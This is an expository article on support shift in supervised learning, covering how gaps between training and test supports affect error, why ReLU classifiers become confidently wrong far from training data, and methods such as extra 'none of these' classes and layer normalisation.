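# Support shift in supervised learning: when the training data miss part of the input space

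## What is support shift, and how does it differ from other changes in the data?

Support shift occurs when some of the inputs a machine-learning model receives in use come from a region where the training data had no chance of containing an example. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a face detector trained on photographs without close-ups. It did well on all benchmarks but failed on pictures in which the face filled the whole image. Training on more photographs without close-ups would not have fixed the problem, and testing on such photographs would not have revealed it.

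Researchers usually classify changes between training and use by whether the probabilities of the inputs, the labels, or the labels given the inputs differ. Support shift is defined by whether the new data can include inputs that the training data could not, and it can accompany any of these changes.

### Classification, risk and support

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". In supervised learning, an algorithm chooses f using training examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels. Theorists treat these examples as random draws from a training distribution with density p(x, y). Pairs are more common where the density is high. The pairs that arise when the classifier is used are draws from a test distribution with density q(x, y). Most textbook methods assume that p and q are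 equal.

A loss function ℓ puts a price on each answer. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its expected loss in use,

R(f) = E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)],

and with the 0–1 loss this is the test error, the share of test inputs that f gets wrong. Nobody has the whole of q to average over, so a learning algorithm minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey, spell out the assumption behind this step: with enough examples the empirical risk approaches the true risk, provided that training and test data follow the same distribution. Developers also set aside part of their collection as held-out data and measure accuracy on it. The same proviso applies there. Held-out examples are draws from p, and what they estimate is the error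 under p.

The support of a distribution is the set where its density is positive. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, define it on input-label pairs, as the set of all (x, y) with p(x, y) > 0. The support of the inputs alone is the set of all x with p(x) > 0. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the topological definition, in which x is in the support if every open set around x has positive probability. For most purposes the two definitions agree, but they can differ along an edge that has zero probability. Fang and colleagues ignore such differences, and count two supports as different only if the part they do not share has positive probability.

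### Four relations between the two supports

Fang and colleagues distinguish four ways the training and test supports can relate to each other. In one of their experiments, for example, the task is to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the training images show only 0, 1, 2 and 3. The shares below assume that the digits used are equally frequent.

| Relation | Digits in use | Test inputs outside the training support |
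|---|---|---|
| Supports equal | 0 to 3 | none |
| Training support wider | 0 and 1, for instance | none |
| Test support wider | 0 to 9 | 6 in 10 |
| Partial overlap | 2 to 9 | 6 in 8 |

A support shift occurs when the test support is wider than the training support or only partly overlaps it. The test support then has an in-training part, which the training distribution also covers, and an out-of-training part, which it does not. The out-of-training mass, m, is the probability that a test input falls in the out-of-training part. When the supports are equal or the training support is wider, m is zero, and every kind of test input could have appeared in training.

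The training images in this experiment include both labels, odd and even, but lack some subclasses. For example, the correct label for a 4 is "even", but no training image shows a 4. Fang and colleagues built a similar test from photographs, with 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses of five, and included only two classes from each superclass in the training set. The classifier learns "large carnivores" from bears and leopards and must then classify lions, tigers and wolves. It learns "people" from babies and boys and must then classify girls, men and women. Counting the training labels would not reveal the gap in either experiment, because every label is present. Typical datasets have no subclass labels, as Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) point out in *BREEDS*, so a developer has no list of subclasses to check for missing ones.

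The four relations leave out the case where the supports have nothing in common. To study it, Santurkar and colleagues grouped the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into superclasses and split the subclasses of each superclass at random between training and testing. A model may learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs. Training and testing share no subclasses, so m is 1. *HSFM* (2026) uses a similar benchmark that varies backgrounds instead of breeds: the training images show cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches and bikes, and the test images show both animals with shelves, which never occur in training.

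Usage of the term varies slightly. Fang and colleagues use "support shift" for a change that comes only from the mismatch in support, and "support-distribution shift" when something else, such as the class frequencies, also changes. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise lists support shift separately from a shift in the relation between input and output. The broader usage includes any change that puts test probability outside the training support, even if other things change too. This usage is more practical, because gaps in support rarely occur without other changes in real applications.

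### Covariate shift, class-prior shift and new classes

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how common each habit is but not the risk that goes with it. This covariate shift is also a support shift if nobody in the training data smoked as little as people do after the ban. Otherwise, only the frequencies of the habits have changed.

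The difference matters for the standard remedy, which gives each training example an importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so that an input three times as common in use as in training counts three times. On the out-of-training part, p(x) is zero. *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats the weight there as infinite, and Fang and colleagues call it ill-defined. Either way, reweighting alone cannot fill the gap, because that region has no training examples to reweight.

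Covariate shift requires the conditional probability p(y|x) to stay the same, but p(y|x) is the ratio p(x, y)/p(x), which is 0/0 outside the training support. As Chen and Xia explain, a distribution does not determine its conditional probabilities on sets to which it gives zero probability, so any values there are consistent with p. No amount of training data could confirm or refute the claim that the label probabilities stayed the same outside the support, and the average change in them over the test inputs is an arbitrary number.

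Inputs outside the training support can still have a right answer. Santurkar and colleagues showed human annotators training images in two unnamed groups and asked them to place images of new subclasses in one group or the other. The annotators were only slightly less accurate on these than on new images of the old subclasses. People evidently share a notion of which animals or objects belong together, and it extends beyond the examples they were shown. Covariate shift with a gap can therefore be read as a case where a single labelling rule holds over both the training and test supports, but the training distribution reveals only part of it. How the rule continues outside the training support is then an assumption about the world, which someone has to add to the data.

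Class-prior shift, also called label shift, is the reverse case, in which the class frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. The leading example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) is a classifier trained on chest X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia. The following January, it flags 5% of patients. An outbreak has made the disease more common without changing how a diseased lung looks.

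Under this assumption the input support can grow in only one way. Write both input densities as sums over the classes:

p(x) = Σ_y p(y) p(x|y)

q(x) = Σ_y q(y) p(x|y)

If an input x occurs in use, then q(x) > 0, so at least one term of the second sum is positive. Some class y therefore has q(y) > 0 and p(x|y) > 0. If this class also occurs in training, then p(y) > 0, so the matching term of the first sum is positive and x lies inside the training support. An input can fall outside the training support only if every class that could have produced it was absent from training. Lipton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every class with q(y) > 0 also has p(y) > 0. They add that the task is impossible in general without some assumptions, since the two distributions "might not share support".

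The derivation also shows that if inputs fall outside the training support but all belong to classes seen in training, p(x|y) must have changed, so class-prior shift is the wrong model. In the odd-and-even experiment, for example, the proportions of odd and even may be the same in training and in use, but the images within "even" are different.

A new region of a known class and a new class can both put inputs outside the training support, but only in the first case does the classifier have a correct label to choose. Tamang and colleagues give an example of each. In one, a model trained on dogs on grass is given a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In the other, a model trained only on cats and dogs is given a fox. They call the first covariate shift and the second semantic shift, their term for a change in what the inputs mean, including the arrival of new classes. The classifier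 may label the dog correctly, either by luck or because what it learned happens to extend to the new input. It will mislabel every fox unless it can decline to answer.

A new class can also appear without any new inputs. If a new disease has the same recorded symptoms as an old one, only the pairing of those symptoms with the new label is new. The support of the inputs and the support of the input-label pairs therefore need separate names. If an input is outside the input support, every pair that contains it is outside the pair support, but a pair can be missing from training even when its input is present.

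*Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example of how this can happen with familiar classes. A start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from sick patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. Suppose, for simplicity, that age is the only input. The training data then contain many men of 70, all of them sick, but the clinic will also send healthy men of 70. The pair (70, healthy) is therefore outside the support of the training pairs, even though the input 70 is within the support of the training inputs. Fang and colleagues regard such changes as very rare, and their method checks only the inputs for gaps. They may be right about photographs, where the picture mostly determines the label, but their view seems optimistic for tabular records, because collecting each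 class from a different place can produce this kind of gap.

Storkey's chapter also describes two general mechanisms that can cause support shift. In sample selection bias, the training density of an input-label pair is proportional to its true density times the probability that the collector keeps it. For example, if people assembling handwriting data discard illegible characters, the probability of keeping those characters is zero. In source component shift, the data come from several sources, such as factories that make the same product, and the proportion from each source varies. A rise in one factory's share from 5% to 30% changes how often different inputs occur, while a rise from zero may cause support shift if that factory's output differs from everything the other factories made.

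### The effect on the error rate

Every test input lies either inside or outside the training support, so the test error is a weighted average of two error rates:

test error = (1 − m) × error inside + m × error outside.

Take a single numerical input. In training it is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and in use it is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1.25. The out-of-training part runs from 1 to 1.25, which makes m = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Let there be two equally common classes, and let the classifier be right on 98% of inputs inside and on 50% outside, which is what guessing would achieve. Its accuracy in use is

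0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.884,

or 88.4%. The error has risen from 2% to 11.6%, and 10 of those 11.6 points come from a fifth of the inputs. Held-out data still show 98%. They would show it with a million examples, because every one of them lies between 0 and 1. Nor does the 98% put any limit on what happens beyond 1. Accuracy there could be anything from zero to perfect, and the accuracy in use could accordingly be anything from 78.4% to 98.4%.

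In the example, the test inputs below 1 have the same distribution as the training inputs, so the held-out figure applies to them without correction. If the frequencies below 1 also changed, the held-out figure could be wrong for both terms.

Fang and colleagues tested a much more severe case. Their classifiers had to recognise all ten digits. The training set contained only red digits, but the data in use contained equal numbers of red, green and blue ones, so m = 2/3. Four methods that fitted the classifier to the red digits alone reached 38% to 40% accuracy. If those classifiers were right about nearly all the red digits, as is usual on this easy dataset, the formula implies that they were right about roughly a tenth of the green and blue ones, which is the rate for guessing among ten digits.

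The colour experiment also shows that a gap depends on how the inputs are described. Converting the images to greyscale with matched brightness makes the three colours identical, which removes the gap. Chen and Xia's definitions apply both to raw inputs and to the features that a model computes from them, so the same data can have a support shift under one description and none under another. Discarding a feature is safe only when it has no bearing on the label, as is the case for a digit's colour.

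### Zero density and very low density

The definition depends on whether a density is exactly zero, and no finite sample can establish that, because a region with no training examples may have been missed by chance. If a region has probability r under the training distribution, a set of n independent examples misses it with probability (1 − r)^n. A region with r = 1/10,000 is therefore empty in about 37% of training sets of 10,000 examples. If a region is empty in one such set, its probability could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

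Two distributions can have the same support even when samples from one rarely fall where the other is concentrated. Suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test inputs follow one with mean 5 and the same standard deviation. Both densities are positive along the whole line, so the supports are equal and m is zero. Yet 84% of the test inputs exceed 4, and a training set of 10,000 examples has about a 73% chance of containing none above 4, so the learner faces much the same problem as under a support shift. Drawing a usable boundary around the training support therefore requires choosing a density threshold below which the examples are too few to determine the label.

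Statisticians who estimate the effect of a treatment without a randomised experiment face the same problem, and call the condition they need overlap, positivity or common support. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) defines e(x) as the probability that a person with characteristics x receives the treatment, and requires it to lie strictly between 0 and 1. If everyone with characteristics x is treated, the data contain no untreated people to compare them with. If we pool the training and test inputs and treat "comes from the test distribution" as the treatment, the out-of-training part is exactly where e(x) = 1. A classifier needs only e(x) < 1, because training inputs that never occur in use do not reduce coverage. D'Amour and colleagues note a one-sided requirement of the same form for estimating the effect on the treated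 alone.

A combination of characteristics may be missing from the data because it could not occur or because it happened not to. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, calls these deterministic and random violations of positivity. An example of a deterministic violation is clot-dissolving treatment for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. Current guidelines exclude it, so a registry that follows them will contain no such cases, however large it grows. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* makes the same distinction, writes positivity as the inclusion of one support in another, and warns that random gaps cause similar problems in practice. More data from the same source will eventually fill a random gap but not a deterministic one, and telling them apart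 requires knowing how the data came about.

Overlap also becomes harder to achieve as the number of features grows. Suppose each feature falls outside its training range for 1% of test inputs, independently of the others. With 100 features, 0.99^100, or about 37%, of test inputs fall within range on every feature.

D'Amour and colleagues prove a more general result about strict overlap, which requires e(x) to stay between some constant η and 1 − η. With equal numbers from both distributions and η = 0.01, every importance weight must lie between 1/99 and 99. Strict overlap limits how far apart the average values of the features can be, and the limit tightens with the square root of the number of features. For independent features with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference in means can be at most about one standard deviation when there are 100 features, and less than a tenth of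 one when there are 10,000. With that many features, a slight drift in every feature is enough to violate strict overlap. Some weights then fall outside the bounds, although this does not by itself create a region of zero density.

Strong correlation among features loosens the limit. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the limit is less severe for images than their pixel count suggests. Even so, an exact match between training and test supports is a demanding requirement for inputs with many features. A developer can more reasonably ask how much of the test probability falls where training examples are too sparse to determine the answer.

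## Why can a classifier be confidently wrong where it has no training data?

Where there are no training examples, wrong answers add nothing to the training loss. The classifier still returns a label and a confidence for inputs there, because the function it has learned is defined on the whole input space. Both result from fitting data that lie elsewhere.

### What the training loss leaves open

Most of the relevant results concern neural networks, which compute their answers in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinear function to each result, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, A and B, the probability of A depends only on d,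 A's logit minus B's, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Take again the single input that runs from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1.25 in use, and add the following function to d:

h(x) = 200 × [ReLU(x − 1.10) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.15) + ReLU(x − 1.20)].

Suppose we add a triangular bump to d, the log-odds of class A over class B. The bump is zero up to an input of 1.10, rises to 10 at 1.15, and is zero again from 1.20 onwards. All training examples lie below 1, so the training loss doesn't change. But if d was −5 at 1.15, it is now +5, and the prediction there changes from 99.3% for B to 99.3% for A.

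*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) uses bumps of this kind to prove that, for any finite set of points between 0 and 1, two different ReLU networks with three hidden units each give the same output at every point in the set. The bumps in that proof sit in the gaps between the points, which more data would narrow, but no amount of data from the training distribution would fall under a bump beyond 1.

Suppose two candidate rules differ over the training inputs by a small root-mean-square difference ε, and the labels are numbers with random noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that no procedure, including choosing by held-out loss or cross-validation, can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n ε/2σ) of picking the correct rule from n examples, whichever rule is correct. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With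 ε = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 52% for 100 examples and 69% for 10,000, so a large enough dataset would eventually distinguish the rules. Under a support shift, however, two rules can agree exactly on the whole training support, in which case ε is zero and the limit is 50% for every n.

### What settles the answer instead

Where the training data do not determine the answer, something else in the training process must. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the sine function between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. In the training range, its average error was 0.3% of the average size of the true values. In the test range, it was 155.9%. They then gave an identical network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, and the error was 0.3% in both ranges. The new inputs place both ranges on the same circle, so the test inputs no longer fall outside the training data. Greyscale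 had a similar effect when it removed the difference between red and green digits.

They also trained the first network on a ninth-degree polynomial that stays within 0.01 of the sine over the training range but climbs to about 800 at 3π. Beyond the training range, this network's error was 100.5% against the polynomial and 154.3% against the sine. The error against the sine was nearly the same as that of the network trained on the sine. With this architecture, training on either dataset led to much the same extrapolation, which was wrong for both functions.

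Pretraining can also determine how a model extrapolates. When Aguilar and colleagues gave values of the polynomial to TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, it continued them as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Its pretraining had evidently biased it towards periodic behaviour, which would have helped if the data had come from a sine.

The optimiser matters too, because many settings of the weights reach the same minimum of the loss. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that for some networks, some of the weights that minimise the training loss give arbitrarily large outputs away from the training data. Their guarantees that outputs stay moderate hold only for weights that gradient descent reaches from a random start. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial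 time series, treats the optimiser as an implicit prior, meaning a built-in preference among functions that fit the data equally well.

### Why held-out data do not expose the problem

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary images was a poor guide to its rank on the distorted ones.

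In a second experiment, which had a real gap in coverage, a model learned to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina taken with four types of camera. Ten copies of the model, again differing only in random starting weights, varied more on images from a fifth type of camera than on the standard test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each familiar camera type but clearly different calibration on the new one. D'Amour and colleagues connect such failures to a lack of positivity, the overlap condition from observational studies. Because variation between random starts is a problem in medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for it to the test of whether one model outperforms another.

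A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 90% of the inputs to which it assigns 90% confidence. Developers often correct miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. The earlier classifier is 98% accurate on held-out data but 88.4% accurate in use. If it reports 98% confidence on every input, it is perfectly calibrated on held-out data, so temperature scaling has nothing to correct, even though its confidence in use is almost ten percentage points too high.

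### Why confidence can approach certainty

An arbitrary answer does less harm if the classifier gives it low confidence, but a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as an input moves outward in almost any direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is a piecewise affine function. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a single affine map, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a vector of constants. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a. Adding convolutional layers, residual layers or the usual pooling layers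 keeps the network piecewise affine.

Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that αx travels along a ray away from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. In this last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l),

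where v_k is the row of V for class k. Let k be the class with the largest value of v_k·x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, without limit. Its probability is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap)),

with one term in the sum for each other class. Every term shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region. If two rows were identical, the gap between the scores of those two classes would stay constant, and the classes could share the probability however far the input moved. Hein and colleagues think this is very unlikely in a normally trained network, and if it did happen, the theorem would still apply to inputs outside that region. "Almost any direction" excludes the rare directions in which two different rows tie for the largest value. The proof does not depend on how the weights were set, so it applies to both untrained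 and carefully trained networks.

Let d = 3x in the last region. The confidence is then 0.953 at x = 1 and 0.9999 at x = 3, whatever the true label. Suppose the training data end at x = 1 and every input above 2 belongs to class B. The classifier then wrongly chooses A at x = 3, with confidence 0.9999. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It would be about 9 for this mistake, compared with 0.05 for the correct answer at x = 1, but the training loss doesn't include the mistake because there is no training example at x = 3. A temperature of 2 would lower the confidence at x = 3 to 0.989, but the confidence would still reach 0.9999 at x = 6.

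High confidence far from the data is a property of this kind of function, and other classifiers behave differently. In a radial-basis-function network, each training point x_i contributes to the logits an amount proportional to exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), which fades with distance. Far from all training points every logit is close to zero, so the K classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues prove that each probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point reaches

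(1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. For two classes with γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of about 2.5 is enough to keep the confidence below 51%. The labels out there are no more accurate than before, but the confidence no longer misleads.

Hein and colleagues considered such a guarantee for neural networks an important open problem. One later approach fits a probability density to a ReLU network's features and treats low density as lack of evidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model of single-cell responses, relies on a theorem that this evidence falls to zero far from the training data. The theorem requires the network's affine map in each region to have linearly independent rows, so that the features keep moving as the input moves away. It does not rule out high evidence for an input outside the training data whose features coincide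 with those of a training example.

### Measured confidence on unfamiliar images

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ray eventually leaves the range of valid images, and the theorem does not apply to images directly. Hein and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on one image collection and measured their average confidence on others. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On pictures from other collections, which belonged to none of these classes, its average confidence was about 0.74 to 0.80, compared with the 0.10 it would have had if it had given every class equal probability.

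They also tried to lower the confidence through training. In each training step, half of the images were noise, and a second loss term penalised confident predictions on the noise images. The classifier was still overconfident on slightly altered noise images. The full method, adversarial confidence-enhanced training, therefore searches near each noise image for the version on which the classifier is most confident, and penalises its confidence there. The table gives average confidences for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

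| Images shown | Ordinary training | Adversarial confidence training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| 100 other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

The method did not reduce accuracy, as the test error was 8.87% before and 8.44% after. Confidence fell to the ideal value on noise and dropped sharply on house numbers, but it did not fall at all on CIFAR-100 or the classrooms. A classifier for handwritten digits showed the same pattern, with confidence falling from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothing but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. The extra loss term constrains the classifier's output on noise, and its effect carries over to some other images, but the output on natural photographs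 of unfamiliar things is as unconstrained as before.

Adversarial confidence training also did not remove the behaviour that the theorem describes, but only moved high confidence further out. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the median factor was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after adversarial confidence training.

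### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data, which seems to contradict the theorem. This constant is the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same answer for every input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it matches the class frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it gives each class 10%, the lowest confidence possible.

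The experiments covered eight datasets of images and text, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple second model to tell it apart from the training data. Its score was 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if they were perfectly separable. They also measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the best constant prediction, repeating the training five times. With few exceptions, the distance fell as the score rose.

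According to Kang and colleagues, a trained layer responds strongly to the few directions in its input that the training examples use. An unfamiliar input tends to align less well with these directions, so its signal comes out weaker and weakens further with each layer, until the biases dominate the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant answer. Measurements on two small image datasets and on ImageNet supported each step. Kang and colleagues also derived part of the mechanism mathematically for deep ReLU networks trained by an idealised form of gradient descent.

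They also found exceptions. When they altered digit images to mislead a classifier, the internal signals became stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant. For a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, predictions moved towards the constant when they blurred the photographs, but not when they corrupted random pixels. The model predicted higher ages for the corrupted faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

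These results call for some caution. The score measures how easily two datasets can be told apart, so a test set made up of one familiar kind of training image would also score high, although it involves no support shift. For the product review dataset, Kang and colleagues also kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when wrong, so this choice probably made the drift look stronger.

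Both results can hold because they concern different changes to the input. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, whereas the theorem of Hein and colleagues lets the length grow without limit. An input in an unfamiliar direction can produce a smaller logit gap because it aligns poorly with the weights, but sufficient length makes up for this. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, doubling the input doubles all the logits. If an unfamiliar input of length 1 produces a logit gap of only 0.06, the confidence is 51.5%. Multiplying that input by 100 raises the gap to 6 and the confidence to 99.8%.

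Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also regard the two results as compatible. They restrict the claim of unlimited growth to networks with numerical outputs and no normalisation, and note that softmax probabilities are bounded. This bound does not prevent a classifier from being overconfident, because it still allows a confidence of 1.

A classifier can be falsely certain even when pixel values stay within their valid range. When Hein and colleagues clipped their enlarged noise images back to values between 0 and 1, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%. Their results on photographs fit the drift toward a constant answer somewhat better. Average confidence fell from 0.949 on familiar images to between 0.74 and 0.80 on unfamiliar ones, which is still much closer to certainty than to the constant answer of 0.10.

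Drifting towards the constant prediction also does not by itself make decisions cautious. Kang and colleagues set up a task that gave a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar, because its best constant prediction was −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier that chose the most probable option almost never abstained, because none of its training examples had "abstain" as the best answer and so its constant prediction did not favour abstaining.

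### Inputs close to the training data

A typical support shift involves a new breed, a new camera or an unfamiliar digit rather than enormous inputs or noise, and the new inputs resemble the training data in most respects. The theorem does not cover such inputs, because it describes a limit and does not specify how far along the ray high confidence begins. The drift towards a constant is more relevant. Kang and colleagues found the same tendency on two of the benchmarks by Santurkar and colleagues, in which the test images show new subclasses of known classes. But they report averages over whole test sets, which can fall while many individual images still receive confident wrong labels.

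Under the proposed mechanism, the signal weakens if an input doesn't match the directions that the network uses, but an unseen subclass may match them very well. For example, a handwritten 4 contains a long vertical stroke, as does a 1. If the classifier that learned odd and even from the digits 0 to 3 relies on that stroke to recognise odd digits, it will produce a strong signal for the 4 and wrongly label it odd. The same kind of overlap would favour the right label if a network that learned "large carnivores" from bears and leopards were shown a lion. In both cases the confidence reflects how closely the input resembles the training examples, not whether that resemblance is a good guide to the label.

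The measured confidences support this. The average for CIFAR-100 images was 0.764, which is possible only if more than half of them received a confidence above 0.5, although none belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. Because the classes are new, these figures measure only the classifier's confidence, not how often it would mislabel a new subclass. Ziomek and colleagues kept the task the same but left a group out of the training data. They trained networks to estimate age from photographs of faces, excluding all faces in the dataset's ethnic category "Others". Their best network explained 68% of the variation in age among new faces from the groups used in training, and 47% among faces from the missing group.

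### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

If the known classes must share all the probability, one of them will always look likely. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add one more class, meaning "none of these", and give its logit a different form. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features g_j(x) in the network's last hidden layer. The extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares,

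z_extra(x) = Σ w_j g_j(x)² + b, with every w_j > 0.

As the features grow, their squares grow faster, so the extra class's score eventually exceeds the others. Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of an original class can no longer tend to 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, they also prove that the extra class has the highest probability in the limit for almost any direction.

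The extra class is guaranteed to overtake the others eventually, but this may happen only far from the training data. In the earlier example with d = 3x, if class B has a logit of zero and the extra class has a logit of 0.1x² − 5, the extra class overtakes class A only at about x = 32. At x = 3, the classifier still chooses A with a confidence of 0.9999. To bring the boundary closer to the training data, Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images that stand in for unfamiliar inputs.

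The evaluation used a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. On all five datasets, between 99% and 100% of very distant inputs (noise scaled by a factor of 10,000) passed with ordinary training, and none passed with the new method. For more realistic unfamiliar images, the new method reduced the share from 51.1% to 6.0% for CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 25.9% for CIFAR-100.

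An extra class with an ordinary logit, trained on the same miscellaneous images, did about as well as the squared logit on the realistic tests, letting through 5.7% and 27.5% of inputs, but was unreliable on distant inputs. A density fitted to the features, without extra images, was perfect on distant inputs but let through 38.0% and 66.0% of the realistic ones. The squared logit therefore solves the problem far from the training data, while performance near the data depends mainly on the extra images and how closely they resemble the inputs the classifier will receive.

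### Newer networks

Many current networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that the original theorem does not cover. Rocha and colleagues trained small GELU networks on the function x² between −3 and 3 and found that the outputs of 14 of 15 grew without bound on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other. One of their networks returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. These networks predict numbers, not classes, but logits that grew this way would push a classifier's confidence towards 1, as ReLU logits do.

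Some networks use units that level off at both ends, such as sigmoid and tanh. According to *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), the outputs of these networks approach a constant exponentially fast near the border of the training range, and the constant depends heavily on the training data. When Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x², its outputs settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the highest value in the training data was 9. So a network can level off at a value other than the best constant answer.

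Layer normalisation has a larger effect. It subtracts the mean from a layer's outputs and divides them by their standard deviation, which largely cancels any increase in the size of the input. Ziomek and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent. They found that some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit if the network has no normalisation, while a single normalisation layer keeps the average output bounded for every training set. They also trained ordinary-sized networks to predict a structural property of small proteins, then tested them on larger ones. Networks with and without normalisation explained about 60% of the variation among small proteins. Among larger proteins, networks with normalisation explained 50% of the variation and those without it explained 31%.

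Most transformers use layer normalisation. Rashid and colleagues note that it bounds a classifier's logits, so confidence cannot tend to 1 along a ray. Batch normalisation, which rescales by averages taken from the training data, gives no such protection. The bound can still be high, and a gap of 9 between logits is enough for a confidence of 0.9999. Layer normalisation therefore prevents the extreme case described by the 2018 theorem, but overconfidence at ordinary distances persists. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports a long tail of highly confident predictions on clearly unfamiliar images after standard training. Its remedy builds on the approach of Hein and colleagues but replaces noise with generated images from ambiguous regions. This lowers confidence on unfamiliar photographs, even for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

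Comparing several networks does not reliably expose the errors either. Disagreement between copies with different starting weights is a useful warning, but copies with the same architecture can also extrapolate in the same wrong way. Rocha and colleagues tested ensembles of networks on a wave-like function. For 56.3% of the distant inputs, the training data were enough to determine the answer if one had found the exact rule, but the ensembles were confidently wrong on those inputs.

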